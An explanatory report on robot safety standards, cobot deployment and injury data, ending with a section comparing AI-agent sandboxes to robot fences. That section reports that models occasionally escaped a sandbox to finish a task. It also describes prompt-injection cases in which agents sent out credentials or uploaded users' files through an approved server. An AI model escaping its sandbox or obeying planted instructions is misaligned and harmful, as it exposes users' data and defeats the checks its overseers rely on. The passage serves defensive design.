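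Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are trying to build similar protection from cheap parts. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* describes their prototype, in which two identical computers detect people in camera images. Each computer checks that the other is still working, and if one fails, the other keeps protecting people while the first restarts. The team used a language model only at the design stage, to help turn the text of a safety standard into a distance rule. The computers apply a fixed rule while the robot is running.

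Duplication works less well for cameras than for joint sensors. Two joint sensors are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment, but two copies of one trained vision model can both miss a person in unusual clothing. Their outputs then match, so the robot keeps moving.

### What a performance level measures

Safety controllers can fail too, so standards limit how often they may do so. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a, the least reliable, to PL e. A parallel standard for machinery uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3. Both scales are based largely on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed.

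The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d or SIL 2 for every robot. The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes, as Hartmann and colleagues report:

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Which robots | Moving parts of at most 10 kg, force of at most 50 N and speed of at most 250 mm/s | All others |
| Required level | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 |

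A robot that runs for 6,000 hours a year at the Class II limit would have one dangerous failure of a given safety function about every 170 years. A factory with 100 such robots would have one about every 20 months. Most of these failures would not hurt anyone, since an injury also requires the arm to exceed its limit while a person is within reach.

Class I robots are allowed to fail ten times as often because they can do less damage. A 10-kilogram mass moving at 250 millimetres a second has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, and 50 newtons is roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram object. Contact can still be painful, because 50 newtons is well above the median pain threshold for the jaw in the Mainz experiment. The lower reliability requirement makes safety systems for small robots cheaper.

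The new edition also requires more safety functions. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 for the robot itself, up from just a few in 2011. Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group and works for Universal Robots, writes that every manufacturer has gaps to close before the old edition lapses, probably in spring 2027.

The failure rates in the table cover mainly random faults, such as a broken wire or a worn-out relay. Programming errors have no natural rate per hour, so standards control them through rules for how engineers write and test safety software. The rates also exclude wrong settings, so a safety controller with a low failure rate can still enforce the wrong boundary.

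### The risk in settings that someone can change

A safety controller can enforce only the limits in its settings. Suppose an integrator replaces a 20-centimetre gripper with a 50-centimetre one and forgets to enter the new length. The end of the tool can then extend 30 centimetres beyond the boundary, and comparing the controller's two channels will not reveal the error because both use the old length.

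ISO now requires ways of checking these settings, including checksums. A checksum is a short code that the controller calculates from all the safety settings, so changing any of them almost certainly changes the code. The integrator records the code when the cell passes its acceptance tests. A technician who later finds a different code knows that a setting has changed, but not which one.

A checksum confirms only that the settings match the ones somebody approved. If the integrator entered the wrong gripper length before the acceptance tests, the checksum would not reveal the error. It also does not stop someone who can change the settings and record a new checksum, so the controller needs to restrict who can make changes.

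Changing a fence takes tools and time, and anyone walking past can see the gap. Changing a software boundary leaves the robot's cell looking the same, and someone may make the change over a network from another building. People do climb fences, but that affects only one plant, while one faulty software update can reach every robot in a company.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had no cybersecurity requirements. The new cybersecurity clause requires the manufacturer to assess the threats and, where they could create a risk, to secure the robot's communications and check the identity of users. According to the foreword that BSI reproduces, the clause covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects the robot's safety. The integrator must tell the factory which protections the cell has, such as firewalls and recovery plans, and what the factory must do itself, such as install updates.

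Duplicate channels protect against random faults because both are unlikely to fail at once, but an attacker with access to the settings can alter both together. Software limits therefore need continuing security work that a fence does not. People can discover new weaknesses years after the acceptance tests, even if nobody has changed the robot.

### When a trained model chooses the movements

Some newer robots do much of their work with a learned controller instead of a written task program. The controller takes in camera images and perhaps a spoken instruction, and nobody can review its movements in advance.

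A fence around a fixed robot arm works regardless of what chooses the arm's movements. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time. Barez is mainly concerned with robots in homes and hospitals. A cage is no use there because the robot has to work among people, which would be equally true of a robot with a conventional program.

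Barez proposes safety layers that do not rely on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and an emergency brake. An independent safety controller can provide much of this because it measures what the arm does. Even when a learned controller moves the arm, the safety controller can hold the arm to 250 millimetres a second, keep it out of a walkway or stop it when it pushes too hard. Limits that apply near people also need sensors that reliably locate those people.

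Such limits hold however an instruction is worded, because the safety controller receives no text. This matters because a model's refusals are fragile. Barez reports that several AI-controlled robots rejected openly malicious commands, but that researchers could still get them to do hazardous things using text alone. In the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues add that an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a dangerous movement, since text filters do not check what the robot will physically do. They recommend checking planned actions against physical constraints and also keeping hardware safeguards.

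A learned controller makes the integrator's risk assessment harder. In the fenced cell described earlier, the arm could reach 10 square metres of floor, but its task program used only 5. An integrator who knows the program can concentrate on those 5 square metres, for example when looking for places where the arm could trap a hand. With a learned controller, the integrator has to assume the arm may go anywhere within its limits, at any permitted speed.

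The objects within reach also matter more. An integrator sets force limits for a particular tool and workpiece. If a model directs the robot to pick up a screwdriver that someone left on the bench, a push that was harmless with a padded gripper could cause a deep wound, even though the safety controller measures the same force. The integrator can keep sharp objects out of reach, but this restricts the surroundings as well as the robot, and is much easier in a factory cell than in a kitchen.

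### Harm that depends on the situation

Some harm has little to do with how the robot moves. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Or suppose a laboratory worker asks a robot for a bottle of water and it hands over a bottle of acid. The arm moves slowly, stays in its permitted region and touches nobody, so it breaks no limit on speed, force or space.

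These limits cap only the part of the harm h(a,s) that comes from the arm's motion and force. The rest depends on facts about the situation s that speed and force measurements do not include. Another model could try to judge whether each action is safe, but it would need those facts too.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this with typed commands to industrial machines. One command was to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions a minute, which is safe if the light curtain in front of the machine is clear, but not if someone is interrupting the beam. They wrote 15 pairs of cases like this for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the correct answer was "allow" in one and "deny" in the other.

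Four small language models judged each case under three conditions. They first received only the command, then also the machine's safety rules, and finally also its current state, such as whether a door was locked. Each model answered every case five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model got credit for a pair only if it got both cases right.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
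|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the machine state, the two cases in a pair look identical, so no model, however capable, can reliably tell them apart. The three successes in the first two columns came from random variation between a model's answers. A model that guesses gets one of the two cases right on average.

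Accuracy can hide a model's inability to distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. Given only the commands, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B denied everything. In the full set of 50 cases, 33 were unsafe, so the larger model scored 66 per cent and the smaller one 34. A test set with mostly safe cases would have reversed their ranking.

Adding the state made correct answers possible, but Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94 per cent of cases. When the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, the better models mostly reversed their answers, so they were responding to the values and not just to a longer prompt.

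Taukoor and colleagues also tried two filters that screen text for harmful content. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of the 49 commands that the researchers had classed as harmless under normal conditions.

The test is small, the researchers wrote it themselves, and no commands went to a real machine. The models also received clean and complete state readings, which a factory cannot always supply. All four models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their errors with full information are little evidence of what a stronger model would do. Missing information, however, is a problem for a model of any strength.

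A simple program that applied the safety rules to the machine state got all 15 pairs right. The same rules defined the correct answers, so this result was guaranteed, but it shows that these decisions can be made without a language model once someone has written the rule and installed the sensor. Taukoor and colleagues recommend making the final check against trusted, current readings and keeping the machine's own interlocks. They also warn that the state may change between the check and the action.

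The same approach could prevent some errors with chemicals. A laboratory could put a barcode on every bottle and keep the gripper closed unless the code matches the request. The check would then require a scanner rather than a judgment about what the act means. This works only for mistakes that someone has foreseen, and only if the label is correct. A robot that does a few jobs in one laboratory might need a dozen such rules, but nobody could write enough for a household robot that accepts any request.

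### Walking robots and the safe stop

Nearly all the protections described so far stop the robot. The OPC Foundation, an industry group that standardises data exchange between machines, defines a robot's safe state as one that is free of hazards. An arm bolted to the floor is usually close to that state when it stops, though it may still be clamping someone or holding stored energy. But a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone.

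If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, compared with the 1.6 joules transferred in the chest contact calculated earlier at the permitted speed. Only part of the energy of a fall would go into a person, but designers cannot assume that cutting the power is harmless. The safety controller might have to make the robot crouch first, which is possible only while balance control still works, so the function that has to be reliable is much more complicated than a switch.

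IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when standing still. ISO also found that existing standards left gaps when it proposed a new one. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. Companies were already using actively balancing machines when ISO made its proposal.

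The new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part is planned on how to install them. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Novanta sells robot components and takes part in the drafting.

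### European law on trained safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament lists six categories of product that the Regulation requires an outside body to assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

This category covers the part of the robot that protects people. A trained model that detects people and slows the robot could fall within it, but one that only chooses the arm's movements, under a conventional safety controller, would not be a safety component. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep learned software out of the safety controller.

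It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold it. Read literally, the term seems to exclude such a model, because its behaviour no longer evolves. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial compliance site, argues that the model is covered because its behaviour developed during training and is still hard to predict. This is only one firm's reading. The answer matters because many vision systems do not change after training. CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's association, says in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that an official guide will aim to prevent conflicting interpretations. It adds that manufacturers will have to store data each time safety software makes a decision.

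The compromise text of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) treats software sold separately to perform a safety function as a safety component. It also requires anyone who makes an unplanned digital change to have the machine's conformity assessed again if the change creates a new hazard and calls for significant new protection, just as after a physical change. Manufacturers must also take proportionate measures against malicious outsiders.

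The detailed requirements for AI in machinery do not exist yet. They were to come from the EU's AI Act, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the requirements, and the Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in the meantime. For about a year and a half, manufacturers may have to get trained safety components approved without specific AI requirements in force.

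### Programmable boundaries or fixed ones?

Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues for replacing fences with a "virtual, programmable cage" whose boundaries grow and shrink as people and robots move. A factory can give a robot a new job in an afternoon but has to rebuild a steel fence by hand, so Sharif considers the fence the bottleneck. Sharif also wants manufacturers to combine several cheap sensors of different kinds instead of buying expensive safety-rated ones, and to test the system as a whole.

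Sharif founded 3Laws, a robot safety company, so he stands to gain if factories accept this argument. Nelson Shea works at Universal Robots, which sells arms that factories often use without fences. Nelson Shea describes the 2025 standard more cautiously, saying that a robot cell must protect people but that the integrator may use a fence, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. Yamaha also has an interest in its warning about soft limits, because a manufacturer has reason to disclaim responsibility for a function it has not built to a safety standard.

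Sharif's point about rebuilding fences is sound for a plant that changes its layout often. Fences also depended on robots staying in one place, as Sharif argues, but not on their programs being predictable. A mobile robot has no fixed reach to enclose, so unless the plant fences off every area the robot can enter, the boundary has to move with the robot.

The proposal to use cheap sensors still needs evidence. Huang and colleagues describe their prototype as a path towards PL d, so it is still some way from being a certified product. Using different kinds of sensor does address a weakness, because a camera and a laser scanner are less likely to miss the same person than two cameras are.

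An integrator can use both kinds of boundary on an arm that stays in one place. A software limit can keep the arm out of the walkway and slow it near people, while steel stops on the joints set an outer limit that no setting can change. If the software limit fails, the arm may enter the walkway, but it cannot reach the desks beyond the stops. The factory gives up some flexibility, because a technician has to move or remove the stops by hand before any job that needs the arm to go past them.

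## What counts as collaborative, and what the deployment record shows

A safety controller and force sensors can let a robot arm work without a fence, but whether people can safely stand beside it also depends on its tool, its workpiece and the layout around it. ISO changed its vocabulary in 2025 to reflect this. The new terms make it clearer who has to show that an installation is safe, but they make sales and injury figures for "collaborative robots" harder to interpret, because ISO no longer defines that term.

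### Why ISO stopped using the term "collaborative robot"

Manufacturers sell light, force-limited arms as collaborative robots, or cobots, and ISO used the term in the title of its 2016 technical specification. ISO states in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 that it no longer uses the term. Packaging News quotes the reason: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." The revised American standard, R15.06, takes the same approach, according to Manufacturing Dive.

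IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), from a company that makes industrial safety devices, gives the new definitions. Each one builds on the one before:

- Robot system: the robot, its end-effector, and any sensors and equipment the end-effector needs.
- Robot application: the robot system together with the workpieces, the task program and the machinery that supports the task.
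- Collaborative task: a part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and at least one operator are in the same safeguarded space.
- Collaborative application: an application with at least one collaborative task.

"Collaborative" describes an application, so a robot arm without a workpiece or a task cannot be collaborative. An application can qualify even if a person shares the space with the arm for only a few seconds of each cycle and the arm stands still during those seconds.

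ISO calls a task collaborative if people will be in the robot's space, whether or not they are safe there. The integrator therefore has to protect them without relying on a fence. An application in which an arm swung an exposed blade among workers would still contain a collaborative task, but it could not pass validation. Many people in the industry instead use "collaborative" to mean that a robot is safe to work beside. Jasmeet Singh, head of manufacturing at the technology company Infosys, told Manufacturing Dive that a robot with a sharp tool is not truly collaborative unless safeguards are in place.

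### One arm in two uses

Suppose a factory buys one force-limited arm for two jobs. In the first, the arm uses a padded gripper to place foam pads in the lids of instrument cases while a worker beside it fits the hinges. In the second, it uses a blade to cut the pads out of a foam sheet.

The arm's weight, joint sensors and force limit are the same in both jobs, but a blade concentrates the force on a far smaller area than a padded gripper does. The integrator could probably validate the gripper job with power and force limiting, after checking that the arm cannot hit the worker's head. The cutting job needs some other form of protection.

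The table shows how the definition applies to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Collaborative application? | What protects the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The arm places pads while the worker fits hinges beside it | Yes | Limits on force, pressure and speed |
| The arm cuts foam inside a fence, and the worker passes sheets through a hatch | No | Fence and interlocks |
| The arm cuts foam, then stops with the blade covered while the worker loads a sheet | Yes | Monitored standstill |
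| The arm cuts behind a screen, leaves the blade there and hands the pads to the worker | Yes, because of the handover | Screen during cutting, force limits during the handover |

A heavy welding robot could use the third arrangement just as well as a light arm could. The precaution would be switching off its welding torch rather than covering a blade. The first arrangement depends on features that heavy robots usually lack.

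### How the duties divide

Hartmann and colleagues explain that Part 1 of ISO 10218 mainly addresses robot manufacturers and treats the robot as "partly completed machinery", which becomes a working machine only through integration. Part 2 covers that integration.

The manufacturer is responsible for whatever is the same in every installation, including the arm's safety functions, their reliability and the data on how quickly the arm stops. A manufacturer that sells thousands of identical arms cannot know which of them will be fitted with a blade.

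The integrator chooses the tool, the layout and the protective measures. It assesses the risks of the whole application, measures contact forces where the application allows contact, and tells the user which uses it has validated. In the example, the integrator has to assess the placing job and the cutting job separately.

The user has to keep the installation within those uses, train the workers and maintain the safeguards. If a supervisor swaps the gripper for a blade, the earlier validation no longer applies, even though the arm is unchanged. The 2025 edition also covers misuse that an integrator could reasonably foresee, and a tool swap seems an obvious example. The integrator might therefore fit a coded tool connector that keeps the arm from starting with a tool it has not been set up for.

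A factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself also takes on the integrator's duties. This matters for cobots because sellers promote them to firms with little experience of robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body whose members include robot manufacturers, describes cobots in *How robots work alongside humans* as a quick entry into automation that "most often require no additional safety measures". That may be true of the pad-placing job, but the factory has to assess the risks to find out. A buyer who takes the statement as general advice might skip the assessment and leave the integrator's job undone.

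### What depends on the robot itself

Rosanne Jessop, who manages the Australian and New Zealand branch of the safety firm Pilz, welcomes the new terms. She told Packaging News that a factory can put the same robot in a fenced cell or in an open space, so "a collaborative robot does not exist".

This claim goes too far if it means all robots are equally suited to working near people. Jessop also mentions internal functions that help make a robot safe at close range, and these are features of the robot itself, as are low mass and limited motor force. If an arm had 200 kilograms of moving parts and couldn't sense contact, an integrator could pad its gripper and slow it down, but its motors could still crush someone against a bench.

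ISO's own division of robots into Class I and Class II also depends on properties of the arm itself.

The robot's properties therefore determine which kinds of collaborative application it can be used for. Power and force limiting needs an arm that can limit its force, and monitored standstill needs an arm whose controller can check that it is motionless. But a suitable arm doesn't guarantee safety. The chess robot that broke a child's finger had force limiting, according to its supplier.

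"Cobot" is still a useful name for a type of arm designed to make contact less harmful, but buyers are mistaken if they treat the name as evidence that a particular installation is safe.

### How far the fences came down

The most widely quoted sales figures come from the International Federation of Robotics. Its infographic *Collaborative Robots* reports 57,040 cobots deployed in 2023. *Collaborative robots*, an article by the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, cites the federation for a 2024 count of 64,542. That count is plausible, because the federation's press presentation *World Robotics 2025* (2025) shows cobot installations growing by 12 per cent in 2024, which would give about 63,900. The totals for all industrial robots come from the federation's statistical report, Müller's *World Robotics 2025* (2025).

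| Year | All industrial robots installed | Cobots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 541,302 | 57,040 | 10.5% |
| 2024 | 542,076 | 64,542 | 11.9% |

About seven in eight of the robots that factories installed in 2024 were therefore conventional. The cobots from both years together make up less than 3 per cent of the 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that total installations rose to more than 600,000 in 2025 and that the number of robots in operation reached 5 million. So far, factories have mostly added cobots to their conventional robots instead of replacing them.

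Other firms' counts differ widely. Manufacturing Dive cites the research firm Omdia, which puts cobot shipments in 2025 at nearly 150,000. If Omdia and the federation were counting the same machines, sales would have had to more than double in a year. STMicroelectronics cites an Interact Analysis forecast of about 129,000 a year by 2030, fewer than Omdia counted for 2025. The firms probably define cobots differently or cover different suppliers.

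None of these figures shows how many robots work without a fence. The federation gets its data mainly from robot suppliers, who know what they sold but often not how the customer uses it. For 14 per cent of the robots installed in 2024, Müller has no information even on the customer's industry. The count includes cobots that work behind fences and leaves out conventional robots that share space with people while monitored by a laser scanner. It could therefore overstate or understate how many robots share space with people.

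A cobot may need a guard because its tool is sharp or because the factory needs more speed than the contact limits allow. Heavier loads lower the permitted speed. STMicroelectronics reports that some cobots now lift 25 or 30 kilograms, which makes stacking boxes on pallets a common job for them. Suppose such an arm has 60 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 30-kilogram box. ISO's formula for a brief impact gives it an effective mass of 60 kilograms and a speed limit of about 0.36 metres a second near a person's chest. At that speed, it would take about four seconds to move a box 1.5 metres, compared with less than one second at 2 metres a second. To use the faster speed, the factory would have to keep people away with a fence or a scanner.

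Even without a fence, people may spend little time near the moving arm. A 2020 paper by the federation, available from the British trade association PPMA, describes a wide range of arrangements. At one end, a conventional robot has a separate workspace that people enter from time to time, and it slows down or stops while they are there. Nobody has to shut off the power and secure the cell first, which can cost thousands of dollars a minute in lost production. At the other end, a person and a robot designed for the purpose work side by side. Both can count as collaborative, but the hours of close contact, and so the chances of injury, may differ greatly.

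To find out how many cobots work behind guards, someone would have to survey the factories that use cobots instead of the firms that sell them. The survey would need to record each cobot's guards and tool, and how long people spend within reach of the moving arm. Many companies might refuse to take part, as Bajrami and colleagues found when they studied working cells.

### What injury claims in Ohio show

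Suresh and colleagues assembled what they describe as the largest set of robot injury claims so far. They searched the records of Ohio's state-run insurance system, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, and found 2,399 claims from 2001 to 2020 that might involve a robot. After three reviewers read each claim, 1,076 remained.

Most of the injuries were minor. In 917 cases, or 85 per cent, the insurer paid only for medical care, and the worker missed no more than seven days. The other 159 claims accounted for 91 per cent of the $8.3 million in costs. Claims for six workers who could never return to any job made up about half of all costs. One claim was for a death.

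Amputations were so rare in the claims records that the researchers grouped them with other diagnoses that had fewer than five cases each. But finger amputations were among the most common severe injuries from robot accidents that US employers reported to OSHA. The two sets of records differ mainly because the first includes every claim, however small, while the second includes only severe injuries.

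Many of the Ohio injuries also had little to do with a moving arm. About 58 per cent involved contact with an object or equipment, 21 per cent involved overexertion, and 11 per cent were slips, trips and falls. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power. Fences and force limits would do little to prevent overexertion injuries, such as straining a muscle while loading parts into a robot cell.

The annual number of claims fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and the number involving longer absences fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have contributed. The fall could also have other causes. Factories might have employed fewer people near robots, or large employers might have left the state system to insure themselves. The pandemic also closed many factories for weeks in 2020. Comparing these claims with all injury claims in Ohio would help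 to show whether work with robots became safer or whether work in general did.

The researchers could not calculate an injury rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. A rate per robot would require a count of the robots. Suppose a state had 80 claims and 1,000 robots in the first year, and 40 claims in the last. Claims per 100 robots would have fallen from 8 to 1.3 if the state then had 3,000 robots, but risen to 10 if it had only 400. The first case is closer to the worldwide trend, since annual robot installations grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The rate in Ohio therefore probably fell, but by an unknown amount.

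The figures on cages have a similar problem. The robot was uncaged in 336 claims and caged in 150, but the reviewers could not tell in the other 590, so the true share of injuries with uncaged robots could be anywhere from 31 to 86 per cent. Even an exact share would not show that removing a cage makes injury more likely, because nobody knows how many people worked near each kind of robot. If 70 per cent of the hours near robots were spent beside uncaged ones, those robots would cause 70 per cent of the injuries even if they were no more dangerous than caged ones.

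### Why three-quarters of the injuries were not caused by cobots

Suresh and colleagues classed 815 claims in the Ohio study, or 75.7 per cent, as "collaborative", and this is the figure readers are most likely to misunderstand. In their abstract, they write that these claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. They describe such arms in their introduction as the latest type of robot, so a reader could easily conclude that cobots caused three-quarters of the injuries. In the results section, they describe the same claims more loosely, as involving "worker collaboration with robots".

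The reviewers had little information because each claim's description was only one to three sentences long. They looked for applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. Conventional robots do these jobs too, often inside fences, so a claim from a worker who cut a hand while loading parts for a fenced welding robot could plausibly end up in the collaborative group. They put only 34 claims in the alternative category, "autonomous/automatic". In one of these, a driverless vehicle ran over the hand of a worker who was reaching under it for a safety switch. The remaining 227 claims were undetermined.

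The study's collaborative category covers much more than uncaged cobots. The reviewers identified only 336 uncaged robots in the whole data set, so in at least 479 of the 815 collaborative claims, either the robot was caged or the description did not make clear whether it was.

The dates support the same conclusion. The claims begin in 2001, seven years before Universal Robots sold its first arm. If they had been spread evenly over the 20 years, about 377 would date from before 2008, and the downward trend suggests that the real number was higher. Only 261 claims in the study were not classed as collaborative, so even if all of those came from the early years, more than 100 of the collaborative claims would still be older than that first arm.

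The 75.7 per cent is best read as the share of claims in which the reviewers thought a person had been working with a robot in some way. To reclassify the claims under ISO's 2025 definition, we would need to know whether the worker was in the safeguarded space during the robot's sequence, and the few sentences written for an insurance claim seldom include that detail.

### What this supports about shared space

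The Ohio figures are mildly reassuring about the early years of cobots. Total robot injury claims did not rise as cobots arrived, at least in that state and up to 2020. But cobots were still a small part of the market, and a larger fall in injuries from other robots could have hidden a rise in injuries from cobots. The data also end before 2023 and 2024, when factories installed roughly 121,600 cobots, according to the federation's figures.

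Suresh and colleagues do not report injury severity separately for caged and uncaged robots, so we cannot tell from the small share of serious injuries whether injuries in shared spaces are milder.

A record with no deaths would not prove much about the risk of death either. If no deaths occur in N robot-years of operation, the true rate is probably below 3/N per robot per year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If all 121,600 of those cobots worked beside people for a year and nobody died, the death rate would probably be below 1 in 40,000 per robot per year. If only a tenth of them shared space with people, the limit would be ten times higher, about 1 in 4,000.

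Conventional robots kill very few people, about 1.6 a year in the United States by Layne's count. If roughly 200,000 robots were in use there in a typical year, which is an assumption, that is one death a year for every 125,000 robots. A full year without deaths among 121,600 cobots would therefore not be enough to show that their death rate is as low as that of fenced robots.

The case for letting people and robots share space therefore rests more on engineering measurements than on accident records. Experiments on pain and impact give good reason to expect that a robot arm kept within suitable limits will rarely cause serious injury through blunt contact, although researchers still disagree about some of the limits. The experiments do not measure how often factories stay within those limits after a tool change, a rushed repair or a year of wear.

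Suresh and colleagues suggest that accident reports record the robot's model number, which would distinguish cobots from other arms. Reports would also need to describe the tool and what the person was doing, since the model number would be the same whether the arm held a foam pad or a blade.

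## Sandboxes and permissions as the fences of software agents

Developers have several ways to limit the requests a software agent can send, and most have a rough counterpart in a fenced robot cell.

### The restrictions in use

File isolation limits which folders a program can read or change, and network isolation limits which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both. Suppose an agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send out the user's passwords. If the sandbox limits only files, the agent can still send out anything it can read. If it limits only the network, the agent may be able to alter the system files that impose the limit. The operating system enforces both limits in Anthropic's sandbox, including on any script or program the agent's commands start.

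A tool allow-list names the tools an agent may use. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an email. The agent does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If it has them while it reads an attacker's message, the user's safety depends on the model refusing the attacker's instructions. A filter must judge each action the agent attempts, whereas an agent with an allow-list cannot attempt actions that require tools missing from the list. Iyer and Babu propose withholding each risky tool until a trusted step has occurred, such as the user confirming the recipient. In their tests, this stopped planted instructions from triggering the withheld tools, but it failed when the attacker's text could itself count as the confirmation.

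Narrow credentials limit what other systems will do for the agent. In the hosted version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user's real credential for the code-storage site GitHub never enters the sandbox. The agent uses a limited credential to send its changes to an intermediate server. That server checks that the changes are going to the one branch the agent may alter, then attaches the real credential and forwards them to GitHub.

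Developers also use permission prompts and written instructions, such as a line telling the model never to delete live data.

### Where the comparison with fences is loose

| Restriction on an agent | Nearest counterpart in a robot cell | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | Mechanical stop on a joint | The agent can still ruin everything in the folders it may change |
| Network isolation | Fence with a hatch for parts | An approved site may accept uploads as well as supply information |
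| Tool allow-list | Fitting only the gripper that the job needs | A single tool that runs commands can do the work of hundreds |
| Narrow credential | Limit switch set for one job | An agent may find a broader credential, but an arm cannot find a longer arm |
| Permission prompt | Restart switch outside the gate | The person reads a command instead of looking into the cell, often dozens of times a day |
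| Written instruction | Warning sign | The sign addresses the machine, not the people near it |

A sandbox limits the agent itself, so it is closer to a mechanical stop on a robot's joint than to a fence. It cannot protect what the user puts inside it. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, acknowledges that the company's office agent, Claude Cowork, could damage any file in a folder the user shares with it. Users can reduce this risk by sharing the folder as read-only, or by letting the agent change files but not delete them.

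A sandbox shares the main strength of a fence, which is that it works whatever the program inside does. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's built-in defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence in such a case is to block the outgoing connection and deny the agent access to the credentials file, whatever the prompt contains.

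The hatch in the fence is harder to get right. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher put a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an access key to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. An approved web address lets through any request that the server accepts, whereas a hatch in a steel fence limits the size of what can pass. Anthropic now also checks whose key each request carries.

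Some sandboxes enclose only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts the commands the agent runs, but the agent's file-editing tools and connections to other software still operate directly on the user's computer. This is a little like the rail at the die-casting plant in 1984, which people could get past through the gaps at either end. Users can restrict these tools and connections too by running the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

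### Written instructions as warning signs

When a prompt forbids an action, the agent's tools and credentials still permit it. The instruction therefore has the same weakness as the warning lights that OSHA refused to count as safeguards. Anthropic writes that such measures "shape only what the agent tends to do". *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agent security and finds that many recent designs enforce boundaries through the structure of the system rather than through the prompt.

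The comparison slightly understates how well written instructions work, because developers train models to follow them and models usually do, whereas nobody can train a passer-by to obey a sign. But a company that relies on an instruction instead of removing the permission needs to know how often, and in which situations, the model will disobey.

A sandbox is also more secure if the agent does not try to get around it. Anthropic reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code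 would only influence the model's choices, so a sandbox would still be needed.

### How agents came to work on live systems

Robots started out behind fences and some later worked without them, but software agents have followed a less consistent order. Anthropic's chat product runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code worked from its launch on the developer's own computer, with access to files, the command line and the network. It could read freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or go online. Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025, partly because users had grown tired of the permission prompts.

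Claude Cowork started with more isolation than it has now. Anthropic expected its users to be office workers who could not judge code, so it ran the whole agent in a virtual machine. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the programs that connect the agent to other software on the computer, because some of them had to reach local databases.

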